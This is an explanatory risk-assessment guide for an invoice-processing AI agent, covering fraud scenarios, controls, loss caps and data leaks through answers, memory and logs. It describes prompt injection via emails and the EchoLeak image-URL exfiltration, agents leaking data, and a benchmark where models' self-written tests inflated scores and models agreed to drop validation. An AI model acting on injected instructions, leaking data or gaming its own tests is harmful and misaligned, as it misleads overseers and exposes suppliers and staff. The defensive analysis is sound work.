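| Invoice and mandate scams, business accounts | 1,217 | £28.0 million | £10.6 million (38%) |
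| Invoice and mandate scams, personal accounts | 1,088 | £13.3 million | £9.4 million (71%) |
| CEO fraud, all accounts | 197 | £5.6 million | £1.1 million (20%) |

UK banks must reimburse victims only if they are individuals, charities or very small businesses, which is probably one reason business accounts recovered a smaller share. A company that pays its suppliers $120 million a year is far too large to qualify, so its assessor should rate severity on the full amount stolen.

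The average business case cost about £23,000, and the average payment within those cases was about £13,400. A payment of that size would exceed the agent's $10,000 limit and go to a person. But a few large thefts can raise an average, and a criminal who learns the limit can ask for smaller sums more often.

The company cannot work out its own likelihood of being defrauded from these totals, because they include only successful frauds and leave out businesses that criminals tried and failed to defraud. The same is true of the US figure from IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, which recorded losses of $3 billion from business email compromise in 2025. This is a broader category, and only investment fraud caused larger losses.

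Forgeries are also getting better. In Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, accountants and investigators describe invented suppliers with AI-generated tax forms and websites, and phone numbers answered by AI voice agents. One company director received a payment request with a long email thread attached. The thread appeared to be between the chief executive and the finance chief, and it contained accurate details about the firm. UK losses from invoice fraud still fell over the same period.

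### Four scenarios

The company initially lets its agent create purchase orders, edit supplier records and approve invoices, which saves the clerks some typing. The assessor writes four scenarios based on these permissions.

A stranger sends the agent a forged $8,000 invoice for printer supplies from a firm that does not exist. The agent adds the firm to the supplier list, finds an open order for office supplies with no fixed total, and approves the invoice. The payment goes out that night. Because nobody was expecting the supplies, the fraud goes unnoticed until someone asks why the office budget has run out.

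**A changed bank account.** A packaging supplier bills the company $6,000 three times a month. A criminal who has broken into the supplier's mailbox emails the company from the supplier's real address to say that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the record. Payments for three genuine invoices, totaling $18,000, go to the criminal before the supplier's bookkeeper notices at the end of the month. The company still owes the supplier $18,000.

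A warehouse supervisor colluding with a supplier orders 100 crates at $75 each, receives 60 and signs for 100. The supplier bills $7,500 and splits the extra $3,000 with the supervisor. The order, the delivery record and the invoice all show 100 crates.

**An accidental error.** The agent approves a $2,500 invoice, but the ledger takes too long to respond. The agent submits the approval again under a new reference, both entries go through, and the company pays twice.

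To profit from a forged invoice, an outsider needs the company to accept either a new supplier or a new bank account for an existing one, because otherwise the money would go to a real supplier. Both require a change to the supplier records, so the company can concentrate its checks there.

### What each control stops

| Control | Forged invoice | Changed bank account | Colluding employee | Paid twice |
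|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the invoice to an order and a delivery | Stops it, because nothing arrived | Fails, because the goods were real | Fails, because the supervisor signed for the delivery | Works only if the first invoice used up the order |
| Call the supplier on a known number | There is no known number, which is a reason to hold the payment | Stops it | Fails, because the supplier is part of the scheme | Fails, because the account is correct |
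| Let one person edit supplier records and another approve invoices | Stops it if the editor checks that the firm exists | Stops it if the editor makes the call | Fails, because no record changes | Fails, because no record changes |
| Set fixed limits outside the model | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Help only if they cover that supplier's total | Stop it if they block a second payment for the same bill |
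| Have a person review invoices above $10,000 | Fails, because the bill is for $8,000 | Fails, because each bill is for $6,000 | Fails, because the bill is for $7,500 | Fails, because the bill is for $2,500 |

Human review fails in every column because of the limit, but lowering it would not fix all four cases. A reviewer might ask who ordered the printer supplies, but in the packaging case would see a genuine invoice for goods that arrived and approve it.

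Having people check changes to supplier records is more useful than having them read every invoice. If 30 suppliers a month change their bank details and a call to confirm each change takes ten minutes, the calls take five hours. Reading all 4,000 invoices for two minutes each would take more than 130 hours.

The call works only if the number is trustworthy. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the UK's National Crime Agency and the bank NatWest advise finance teams to use a number they have used before, because a reply in the same email chain may go straight to the criminal. If an agent can edit supplier records, a criminal can get around this advice. The criminal first sends a new phone number, which the agent saves as a routine update. Two weeks later the criminal sends new bank details, and the clerk calls the number on file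 and reaches the criminal. The clerk should take the number from a record that the agent cannot edit and that is older than the request.

UK banks also compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a diverted payment, but a false supplier with an account in its own name would pass the check. Salvador points out that a matching name does not show whether anyone ordered the goods, received them or agreed the price.

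No check on the payment itself stops the warehouse supervisor. The company needs someone else to count the stock, because the missing 40 crates are the only evidence that doesn't come from the supervisor or the supplier. Accountants also recommend searching the supplier list for firms that share a bank account or use a post office box. That search could find an invented supplier, but the crate supplier is a real business and would look normal.

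### One agent in several jobs

When a company divides the work of paying bills, one employee might add suppliers, another raise orders, another sign for goods and another approve invoices. A forger then has to deceive at least two people who see different information, and a dishonest employee has to recruit a colleague.

An agent with access to email, procurement and payments can undo this arrangement without breaking any rule. It reads the forger's email, adds the supplier, creates the order and approves the invoice. The payment run then pays whatever the agent has approved, much as Bankrbot paid based on Grok's post. The records look the same as if three people had done the work, but the supplier, order and approval are all based on one email. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies this concentration of authority, more than invented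 facts, as the main risk of finance agents.

The usual labels for autonomy do not capture the problem. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define four levels for agents that handle money:

- **Level 0:** the agent gives advice and people act on it.
- **Level 1:** the agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions.
- **Level 2:** the agent acts within a policy, and people review its work periodically.
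- **Level 3:** the agent runs the operation with no human check on individual transactions.

The invoice agent fits level 1, which Mao and colleagues call "supervised", although it approves at least 3,000 invoices a month that no person has seen. A level 1 agent that can edit supplier records could easily be more dangerous than a level 2 agent that cannot.

The company could split the jobs among several agents instead of several people. Agents that run on the same model may all accept the same forgery, so this does not restore independent judgement, but it can limit the damage from a single malicious email. For example, one agent could read the mailbox and pass on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and another could approve the invoice without seeing the email. Instructions hidden in the email would then never reach the agent that can approve invoices. This protection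 disappears if the two agents share a login or if the first can send free text to the second.

The simplest fix is to remove the agent's permission to create orders and edit supplier records. This is less convenient for the clerks, but the forger would again have to deceive a person.

### Can software detect the fraud?

The company might prefer to keep the agent's powers and buy a fraud detector. The most relevant test is in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026). The paper generated traffic for agents that buy online services, based on records of 1,647 services and 1,068 payments, and added 20 classes of fraud. In six of these classes, the seller is who it claims to be but takes too much money, so identity checks can't help.

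Srivastava and Paul adjusted their detectors on honest traffic to flag at most 10% of it. On new honest traffic, the detectors flagged 6.5%. In eight of the 20 classes, they flagged fraud no more often than honest traffic, so they did no better than chance.

| Class in the benchmark | Nearest case at the invoice company | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The payment goes to a substituted recipient | Changed bank account | 6% |
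| A genuine seller charges 15% to 70% too much | Inflated bill | 3% |
| The seller takes full price for a cheaper service | 60 crates for the price of 100 | 4% |
| The agent splits a payment to stay under a limit | Two bills for $9,000 | 53% |
| The payment exceeds the agent's limit | Unusually large invoice | 90% |
| The seller provokes repeat payments | Paid twice | 100% |

Each class has only about 30 test sessions, so a detection rate can be wrong by 19 percentage points either way. The count of eight could change in a larger test, but the contrast between 6% and 100% would not.

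A simple check for duplicate charges produced the perfect score. The check also flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident, and it could not distinguish fraud from accident. That hardly matters to the invoice company, which wants to stop both, but someone has to find out what happened before accusing a supplier.

Overcharging is hard to detect because legitimate prices also change. Among the honest purchases, 14.6% cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, so a detector that flagged all of them would be useless. When a purchase order states a price, the invoice company can compare the bill with it exactly, without a fraud detector. Open orders with no fixed total can't be checked this way, so the company should keep them few and small.

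False alarms add up when a company buys several detectors. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest traffic, together flagged 47% of it. Independent false alarms would have produced 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so the detectors' false alarms overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. At the invoice company, a 47% rate would mean 1,880 reviews a month, compared with 260 at 6.5%. Setting one threshold for the combined score fixes this. A looser threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest traffic. The detectors caught 44% of attacks when allowed to flag 10% of honest traffic, and 69% when allowed to flag 20%.

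Both authors work at Gordon AI, which publishes the detector they tested. They gain nothing from reporting that it fails on eight classes, which makes that result easier to believe. The comparison with other tools calls for more caution. A scanner called garak caught none of the frauds visible in an agent's reasoning, but it looks for attempts to talk a model out of its rules, while they built their own tool to find such frauds.

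### When a review pays for itself

Srivastava and Paul also conclude that nobody should review individual payments of the kind they studied. The median payment was 0.7 cents, and they assume that a person's review costs $1, 143 times as much. Running the detectors, reviewing their alarms and the fraud that got through together cost 7.2 times the value of the payments.

This result reverses for large payments, because a review costs about the same whatever the amount. It pays for itself when:

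share of flagged payments that are fraudulent × loss prevented per fraud > cost of a review

Reviewing a flagged 0.7-cent payment saves at most 0.7 cents on average, even if every flagged payment is fraudulent. For $2,500 invoices, a $1 review pays for itself if it stops one fraud in every 2,500 flagged invoices. Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point at a median payment of about five cents. At a median payment of $500, the total cost falls to 21% of the payments' value, nearly all of it from missed fraud. That 21% is not a forecast for any company, because 646 of the 3,000 test sessions contained attacks.

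Checking an invoice properly might cost $10. At 260 false alarms a month, the company would spend $31,200 a year on reviews, which would have to prevent at least 12 or 13 average frauds a year to cover that. Forged invoices cost the company only an estimated $16,000 a year in total, as calculated in the previous section. Five hours of phone calls a month is much better value than the detector, which is worth buying only if it also catches enough duplicate payments and other errors.

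### Agents that check invoices

An agent could also check the invoices itself, and *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models build such agents. It gives models seven jobs of the kind a company might give to a software team. In one, the model has to build an agent that compares 60 supplier invoices with contracts and company policy, and flags those that a person should check. The examples leave out several types of fault, so the model has to ask a simulated manager for the rules.

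Correct decisions count for 30% of the score, the share of bad invoices caught for 30%, naming the fault for 20% and the explanation for 20%. Each model built three agents, and the main score uses the worst of the three results on each invoice. Claude Opus 5's scores varied widely between set-ups.

| Software used for building | With a self-improvement step | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 26% | 97% |
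| Claude Code | 82% | 55% |

In the self-improvement step, the model writes its own tests and revises the agent until it passes them. The step seems to make results worse in one row and better in the other, but Srivastava and colleagues found no significant effect across all seven jobs. Variation between builds more likely explains the difference. One bad agent out of three can ruin the score, so a company that tests one build should not assume the next will be as good.

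Two people also built agents for the invoice task with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and both scored 99%. Agents the model built alone averaged 72%. The people rated this the easiest of the seven tasks. Across all seven, they got 83% of the requirements from the simulated manager, compared with 65% for the best model. Any company can make its own requirements clear by writing down its payment rules before someone builds the agent.

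The model's own tests were unreliable. In one invoice build, the score on those tests rose by 55 points while the score on the real test did not change. When the simulated manager pressed for shortcuts, the models agreed to every measured request to drop validation. The invoice company should therefore set aside some of its own invoices that the builder never sees, and have someone outside the project test the system on them.

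Even 99% on this task would not show that an agent could catch the fraud in the packaging case, because the task is to find invoices that conflict with a contract or a policy. A genuine bill with a criminal's bank account on it can agree with both.

### Limiting the loss

Since every check can fail, the company also needs a limit on what a failure can cost. It could cap total payments to recipients whose bank details are new or recently changed at $25,000 a day. If someone notices the fraud after ten payment runs, then:

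maximum loss = daily cap × payment runs before detection = $25,000 × 10 = $250,000

The earlier scenario of 200 diverted payments of $8,000 would have cost $1.6 million. A reasonable guess is that an attack on that scale would go unnoticed for ten days. A single supplier may take a month to notice a missing payment, but with dozens of suppliers affected, one will probably phone much sooner.

The $250,000 is a true maximum only if the payment system enforces the cap, because an agent that a forger has deceived may ignore an instruction about limits. Payments by every route to the bank also have to count towards the same total. The cap has to cover new suppliers as well as those whose details have changed, or the forger can avoid it by inventing a supplier.

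The company also needs to define "recently" carefully. If the cap covers an account for seven days after the change, a criminal can change the details, wait eight days and then send the invoices. The company should instead apply the cap from the first payment to the new account and keep it in place for 30 days, well beyond the time it expects detection to take.

To see whether the cap would delay honest suppliers, suppose each of the 30 suppliers that change banks in a month sends two average invoices. Their payments total $150,000 a month, or $5,000 a day. The company could lower the cap to $15,000 and still leave plenty of room for these payments, which would reduce the maximum loss to $150,000. Keeping the original cap but halving the time to detection would reduce it slightly more, to $125,000.

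The cap does nothing about the warehouse supervisor, whose supplier has had the same bank account for years.

### Limiting the number of changes

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a gap in amount caps with an agent that has to make one payment of 12 units and three of 4 units each. The payer will be away, so they approve two possible recipients for each payment in advance, the original and an alternative, and allow at most one switch to an alternative. The payer then decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payment. An attacker has taken over the agent, and the payment system cannot yet verify which switch the payer chose.

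If the system limits the total amount that can be switched to alternative recipients, the limit has to be at least 12 units to allow the payer's own switch of the large payment. The three small payments also add up to 12 units, so the attacker can stay within the limit by sending all three to their alternative recipients and the large payment to its old one. All 24 units then go to the wrong recipients, even though every recipient is on the approved list.

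If the system allows one switch, whatever its size, the attacker can send the large payment to its old recipient and switch only one small payment. The other two go to the correct recipients. The wrong payments total 12 + 4 = 16 units.

No rule with the same information can guarantee that fewer than 16 units go to the wrong recipients. Switching only the second payment is one of the plans the payer approved, so the system has to allow it. If the payer wanted to switch the first payment, following that plan sends 16 units to the wrong recipients.

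The result depends on several assumptions:

- The payer has listed every alternative recipient in advance.
- The attacker controls the agent but cannot forge the payer's approval or alter the payment system's records.
- All routes to payment share one counter.
- The payments fall due before anyone can verify the payer's choice.

The gain also depends on the amounts. It disappears when all payments are equal or when the payer allows switches on half of them or more. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 bank transfers, with switches allowed on a quarter of them, limiting the number of switches reduced the worst case by 16% to 17% compared with limiting the amount. On a set of existing payment sequences, the reduction was only 2.7%. Zheng and colleagues measure the money sent to wrong recipients before any recovery but do not estimate how often attackers take over agents.

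The last assumption in the list seldom holds for the invoice company. The company can usually delay a payment for a day while a clerk phones the supplier, and Zheng and colleagues show that the risk in their model falls to zero if verification comes before the deadline. A limit on the number of payments is still easy to add, and would help when a payment cannot wait or the phone call goes wrong. The company expects about two payments a day to recently changed accounts. If they arrive independently, a limit of five a day would delay an honest payment on about one day in 60. An attacker who diverts average invoices would then get $12,500 a day instead of $25,000. The guaranteed maximum stays the same, because three invoices just under $10,000 are enough to reach the cap.

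### The register entry

The first entry covers the changed bank account because it passes more of the company's existing checks than the forged invoice does. A staff panel estimates that six false requests arrive each year and that the agent would accept 20% of them with its original powers. The panel expects 2% to succeed with the controls in place.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The company pays a supplier's invoices into a criminal's account. |
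| Actor and access | An outsider who can read and send the supplier's email. |
| Gain and effort | About $18,000 for one stolen mailbox and a short message. |
| Cause | An email asks the company to change the supplier's bank details. |
| Path | The agent edits the record and approves genuine invoices. The nightly run pays them. |
| Harm | $18,000 in a typical case, or $1.6 million if someone diverts 200 payments. |
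| Who is affected | The company, which still owes the money, and the supplier, which waits for it. |
| How it is noticed | The supplier asks why it has not received its money. |
| What can be undone | A clerk can correct the record at once. The bank may recover some of the money. |
| Rating before controls | Impact 3, likelihood 5 (74% a year). Expected loss $21,600 a year. |
| Controls | The agent can no longer edit supplier records. A clerk calls a number that predates the request. The payment system blocks unconfirmed accounts and enforces the $25,000 cap and the limit of five payments. |
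| Rating after controls | Impact 3, likelihood 4 (11% a year). Expected loss $2,160 a year. |
| Largest loss after controls | $250,000, if someone notices within ten payment runs. |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable. |
| Reassess when | The agent gains a new permission, the company changes a limit, or a false request succeeds. |

The likelihood rating drops by only one point although the expected loss falls by 90%, which is a good reason to record both. The calls take about 60 hours a year, which costs $2,400 at $40 an hour. This is far less than the $19,440 that the calls and the other controls together are expected to save.

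The residual risk is an expected loss of about $2,160 a year and a small chance of losing as much as $250,000. It remains mainly because a clerk in a hurry may mark an account as confirmed without phoning, or an accomplice at the supplier may answer the call. The panel guessed that 2% of false requests would succeed, and the company can test this by sending itself false requests and counting how many get through. If 10% succeeded, the expected loss would be $10,800 a year.

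The finance director, or someone else with authority over the company's money, should decide whether to accept the $250,000 figure, rather than the head of accounts payable, who is responsible for the controls and so has an interest in calling them sufficient. The forged invoice, the warehouse supervisor and the double payment each need a separate entry, because the phone call that is the main control in this entry would not stop any of them.

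## Example: data leaks through outputs or logs

The first step in the second assessment is to find out where the agent's data goes, because a leak may leave no sign. The company still has its data after someone else has copied it, whereas a fraudulent payment eventually leaves a gap in the accounts.

In this example, the agent has a tool for searching the company's shared files, so that it can check invoices against contracts. Staff can also ask it about payments. It has access to bank details, contract terms and the names of the employees who raise and approve orders. The company has 1,500 suppliers, including 300 sole traders.

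### Where one account number goes

A self-employed joiner emails a $2,500 invoice that includes a bank account number. By the next morning, the number is stored in eight other places.

| Place | How the number gets there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The harness copies the invoice into the model's input. | The model's provider, which may keep a record for a time |
| Retrieved documents | The agent searches for the joiner's contract, which repeats the number. The search index holds another copy. | Anyone whose search returns the contract |
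| Memory | The agent saves a note about the joiner, including the account it checked. | Anyone whose later session loads the note |
| Tool calls | The agent sends the number to the supplier database for comparison. | People who can read that database's logs |
| Answer | The agent reports to a clerk that it approved the invoice, and includes the account. | The clerk, and anyone the clerk forwards it to |
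| Trace | The logging software stores all of the above in one record. | The company's engineers |
| Monitoring service | The company exports the trace. | The service's staff and subcontractors |
| Backups | A nightly job copies the traces and the memory. | IT staff, possibly long after someone deletes the original |

The company needs the number in the supplier record to pay the joiner, and it needs to compare that record with the invoice. It doesn't need most of the other copies of the number.

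The trace is the most useful copy for a thief because it puts the account number next to the order number, the usual amount and the clerk's name. A forger could use these to write a convincing request to change the joiner's bank details. A leak would also make the fraud in the previous section more likely.

### How the data gets out

In the simplest leak, the agent gives information to the wrong person. For example, a trainee asks when the company will pay the joiner, and the agent replies with the joiner's home address and account number as well as the date, which is all the trainee needed.

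Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions from a user's email and files, had a fault of this general kind. Companies can label a message as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The fault lasted at least about three weeks, and possibly longer, because Office365ITPros could not tell whether the error was new or had always been there.

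Microsoft replied that people saw only information they were already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. The disclosure was probably small, since most people already know what is in their own sent mail. But the control had failed in a folder where confidential messages routinely end up, and customers noticed before Microsoft did.

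A company can check such a control in a few minutes. For example, Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. The check is worth repeating in every application, because labelled content excluded from Copilot in some Office programs can remain available to it in others, such as Teams, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*.

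Displaying an answer can also leak data. Suppose an attacker emails the invoice agent a prompt injection, and the agent writes an answer containing an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and ends in the joiner's account number. Many programs fetch images automatically when they display a page. The request would send the account number to the attacker, and the clerk would see at most a broken picture.

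EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed this kind of leak. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into the address of a link. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single crafted email could get past several of Microsoft's defences, including its prompt injection detector, without the victim clicking on anything.

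The security firm Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw was open for at least four months and could have exposed anything in Copilot's context. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. The invoice company can block this route by preventing the program that displays answers from loading outside addresses, which works whatever the model writes.

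A tool call can leak data even without an attacker. For example, the agent might email the joiner to query a price and attach the whole contract folder, which includes a competitor's rates. The invoice company could let the agent email only the address on the supplier's record and attach only that supplier's own invoice. In September 2026, *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that AI agents had left screenshots containing technology companies' sensitive data publicly accessible.

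An agent's memory can also leak data, in a less obvious way. The finance director asks the agent for the total paid to an employment lawyer, and the agent saves the answer. A week later, a clerk who cannot open the legal invoices asks about the same lawyer and gets the saved total. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) points out that access controls on the original data do not stop the system from serving a stored result to someone with fewer rights. Each saved note should therefore carry the access restrictions of every document used to produce it.

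A similar mix-up happened at OpenAI in March 2023, although the cause was a software cache, not an agent's memory. Some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and later reported that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

Logs can leak even when the agent works correctly. In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet with no password. The researchers found it within minutes by checking about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses for unusual open ports. One table held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text.

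DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz announced the finding on a Wednesday, which was 29 January. The oldest log entries were from 6 January, but they do not show how long the database was exposed. It is also unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone else had found the database first.

Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) describes an open storage bucket at the AI service 302.ai that held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The news site Cybernews found the bucket, and nobody has confirmed malicious access. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents.

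Security researcher HD Moore found a way to detect leaks that the leaking company has not noticed. Between July and November 2026, his team sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a different fake secret, such as a password or a key to an empty account. If anyone tried to use a secret, the team knew which provider had received it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that intruders had breached three providers without the providers' knowledge, and that some resellers logged prompts. The invoice company could do something similar by adding an invented supplier, with its own email address, to the traces it exports.

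### Files that staff could open but never found

Suppose somebody once shared a folder of signed contracts with the whole company, and nobody changed the setting back. Any employee could have opened the folder since then, but only if they knew where it was. The company then adds a new AI search tool that reads every file it has access to and finds passages by meaning. A clerk who asks what the company pays for joinery may now see the joiner's full contract and perhaps a confidential settlement with a former carpenter.

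In *Where to look for generative AI risks*, Stackpole illustrates the same effect with the example of a hiring manager who asks for salary benchmarks and gets executives' pay. The MIT Center for Information Systems Research, which based the underlying research on 62 interviews with data and technology executives, classes this as a gap in controls that the companies had not previously detected.

The search tool gives nobody any new rights, but it makes a leak more likely because it reduces the effort of finding confidential information from days of browsing to one question. The clerk may not even have been looking for anything confidential.

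Two faults can produce the same answer. If the agent searches with its own login, it may show the clerk files that the clerk has no right to open. The company can fix this by running each search with the permissions of the person who asked. That fix would still leave the 2019 folder exposed, because the clerk has permission to open it.

Checking the permissions on every old folder could take months. In the meantime, the company can limit the search to the few folders that contain current contracts and purchase orders. Microsoft also offers a setting, Restricted Content Discovery, that hides whole sites from Copilot. Such a setting makes a file harder to find but does not stop an employee who already knows where it is from opening it, so the company still has to correct the permissions.

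### Leaks inside the system

Checking only an agent's final answers would miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task involved 29 sensitive facts, of which the agent needed three. The researchers counted a leak when any of the others appeared somewhere it was not needed. They ran each task with one agent and again with two, one of which delegated work to the other.

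| Where the researchers looked | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Data sent to tools (smaller sample) | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

The two-agent systems leaked less in their answers but more overall. In 41.7% of all runs, the answer contained no leak but a message or the memory did. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, an auditor who read only the answers would have missed three in five of the leaking runs. In the smaller sample, logs leaked even more often than tool calls (85% versus 74% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because they also recorded the agents' reasoning.

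These rates are not forecasts for the invoice company, because the models date from 2024, half of the tasks included an attack, and the definition of a leak covers even messages between two agents in the same company. The rate for messages also ranged from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large, though messages leaked data more often than answers did with all five models. The two-agent design in the previous section would avoid much of this problem, because it limits what the first agent can pass on.

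Newer models also leak data in ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested three unnamed models on 12 tasks with no attacker, in two separately built environments. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to an outside partner but leave out a note about whether to sue that partner. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks.

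The agents passed at least 80% of the individual safety checks, but each run included several checks, and failing one made the whole run unsafe. Good results on one set of tasks also did not reliably predict good results on another. In Singapore's environment, one model handled data safely in all 60 runs of the tasks Singapore had designed, but in only 33 of 55 completed runs of Korea's tasks.

An agent can also appear safe because it does very little. Baek and colleagues therefore did not score a safety check if the agent never reached the risky step, such as sending the email. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar complication in 125 simulated office tasks. Each task had four facts the recipient needed and four the agent should have withheld.

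| Model | Tasks with at least one leak | Needed facts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate of nine models, but it passed on little more than half of what the recipient needed. A company that chose a model by leak rate alone would therefore get an agent of little use. Fu and colleagues also found that agents generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and more in reports to superiors than in messages to junior staff. The invoice company should therefore test the agent's answers to employees as carefully as its emails to suppliers.

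More capable models do not solve the problem. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied conversations between agents and found that reasoning models leaked more than comparable models without reasoning, and that agents leaked more in longer conversations. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases and found that they often collected sensitive data they did not need. Instructions not to do so prevented only a small fraction of this collection.

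Withholding the data from the agent would be more effective. A small program could read the account number on the joiner's invoice, compare it with the supplier record and give the agent only the result, "match" or "no match". The number would then never reach the agent's memory, answers or traces.

To test such a control, a tester has to look at what each part of the system receives. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) records the data that reaches each tool, including ticket descriptions and handover notes that never appear in the agent's answer. The invoice company can put a unique, invented account number on a test invoice, let the agent process it on a copy of the system, and search all eight places in the first table for that number. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of this research, found no benchmark that follows data through databases, search, tools, memory and other agents under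 a single policy.

### Why keep logs at all?

The company needs logs to investigate failures such as a misread total or an approved forgery. IMDA lists monitoring, debugging and accountability as the purposes of logging, and Stackpole recommends recording prompts, outputs and human interventions wherever AI influences a decision. A company that followed this advice exactly would have a single store containing almost everything it is trying to protect.

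Deleting logs quickly only partly solves the problem, because people often discover failures late and may still need the logs. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police in its logs and about seven months to discover one case of unauthorised access, so even six months of logs might not be enough.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

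These rules would not apply to the invoice agent unless the company added the clerk score.

The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for keeping personal data, but a company may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the data requires, and may collect no more than that purpose needs. The company therefore has to choose a retention period for its traces and be able to justify it by more than a possible future need.

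The two laws conflict less than they appear to. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it does not require logging the full text of every prompt. A log entry could record that the agent approved a particular invoice at 14:02, after the account check passed, without including the account number.

UK companies generally have to keep their financial records for six years. This duty covers the invoice and the ledger entry but not the agent's reasoning about them, so the company should not use it to justify keeping traces for that long.

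### What each safeguard costs an investigator

The company can limit the damage from a leaked log in four main ways. Each of them makes it harder to investigate a failure.

| Safeguard | What it does | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes or replaces sensitive details | The ability to see exactly what the agent saw |
| Separate stores | Keep the list of events apart from the text of invoices and answers | Time, because someone has to match the two |
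| Short retention | Deletes old records | Evidence of anything discovered late |
| Restricted access | Limits who can open the records | Speed, and the help of colleagues who might recognise the problem |

Redaction is the most useful of the four for bank details, but investigators still need to tell one account number from another. Suppose a criminal has changed the joiner's account number. If the logging software replaces every number with "[removed]", the old and new numbers look the same and the investigator cannot see when the change happened. If it replaces each number with its own code, such as A17 for the old account and B52 for the new one, the change remains visible.

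The company has to generate these codes with a secret key or keep them in a protected table. A standard formula without a key would not be enough. A UK account number has eight digits, so a thief who knew the bank branch could run all 100 million possibilities through the formula to find the match. The codes remain personal data under the GDPR as long as the company can turn them back into account numbers.

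Software finds account numbers more easily than other secrets. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a search for planted markers found 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%, and adding a language model that could recognise paraphrases raised it to 93%. A sentence such as "we pay them well below the usual rate" discloses a contract term but contains nothing a pattern would match. The company could use patterns for bank details, but for contracts it would do better to keep the text out of the exported trace.

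The effect of redaction also depends on where the company applies it. In another test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31%. When they applied redaction inside the system, those internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required one agent to share legitimate information with another. The invoice agent would probably lose fewer tasks, because it needs to know only whether two account numbers match.

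Even a well-redacted trace can reveal facts about a person. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the tool calls that agents had made for 1,000 invented people and asked them to guess 17 facts about each person. The models were right 18.0% of the time without the tool calls, 26.3% with those from one task and 32.8% with those from four linked tasks. They guessed specific identifiers correctly only 35 times in 16,000.

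On this evidence, removing names and numbers protects identities fairly well but does not hide patterns. A series of invoices for insolvency advice might still let the monitoring service infer that the company was in financial trouble. Most of the useful clues were in the data the agents sent to the tools and the data they got back. Duan and colleagues found that the data sent to tools raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points over a record of only the names and order of the calls, and the data returned raised it by 10.0. This supports sending the monitoring service a list of events and keeping the contents in a separate store inside the company.

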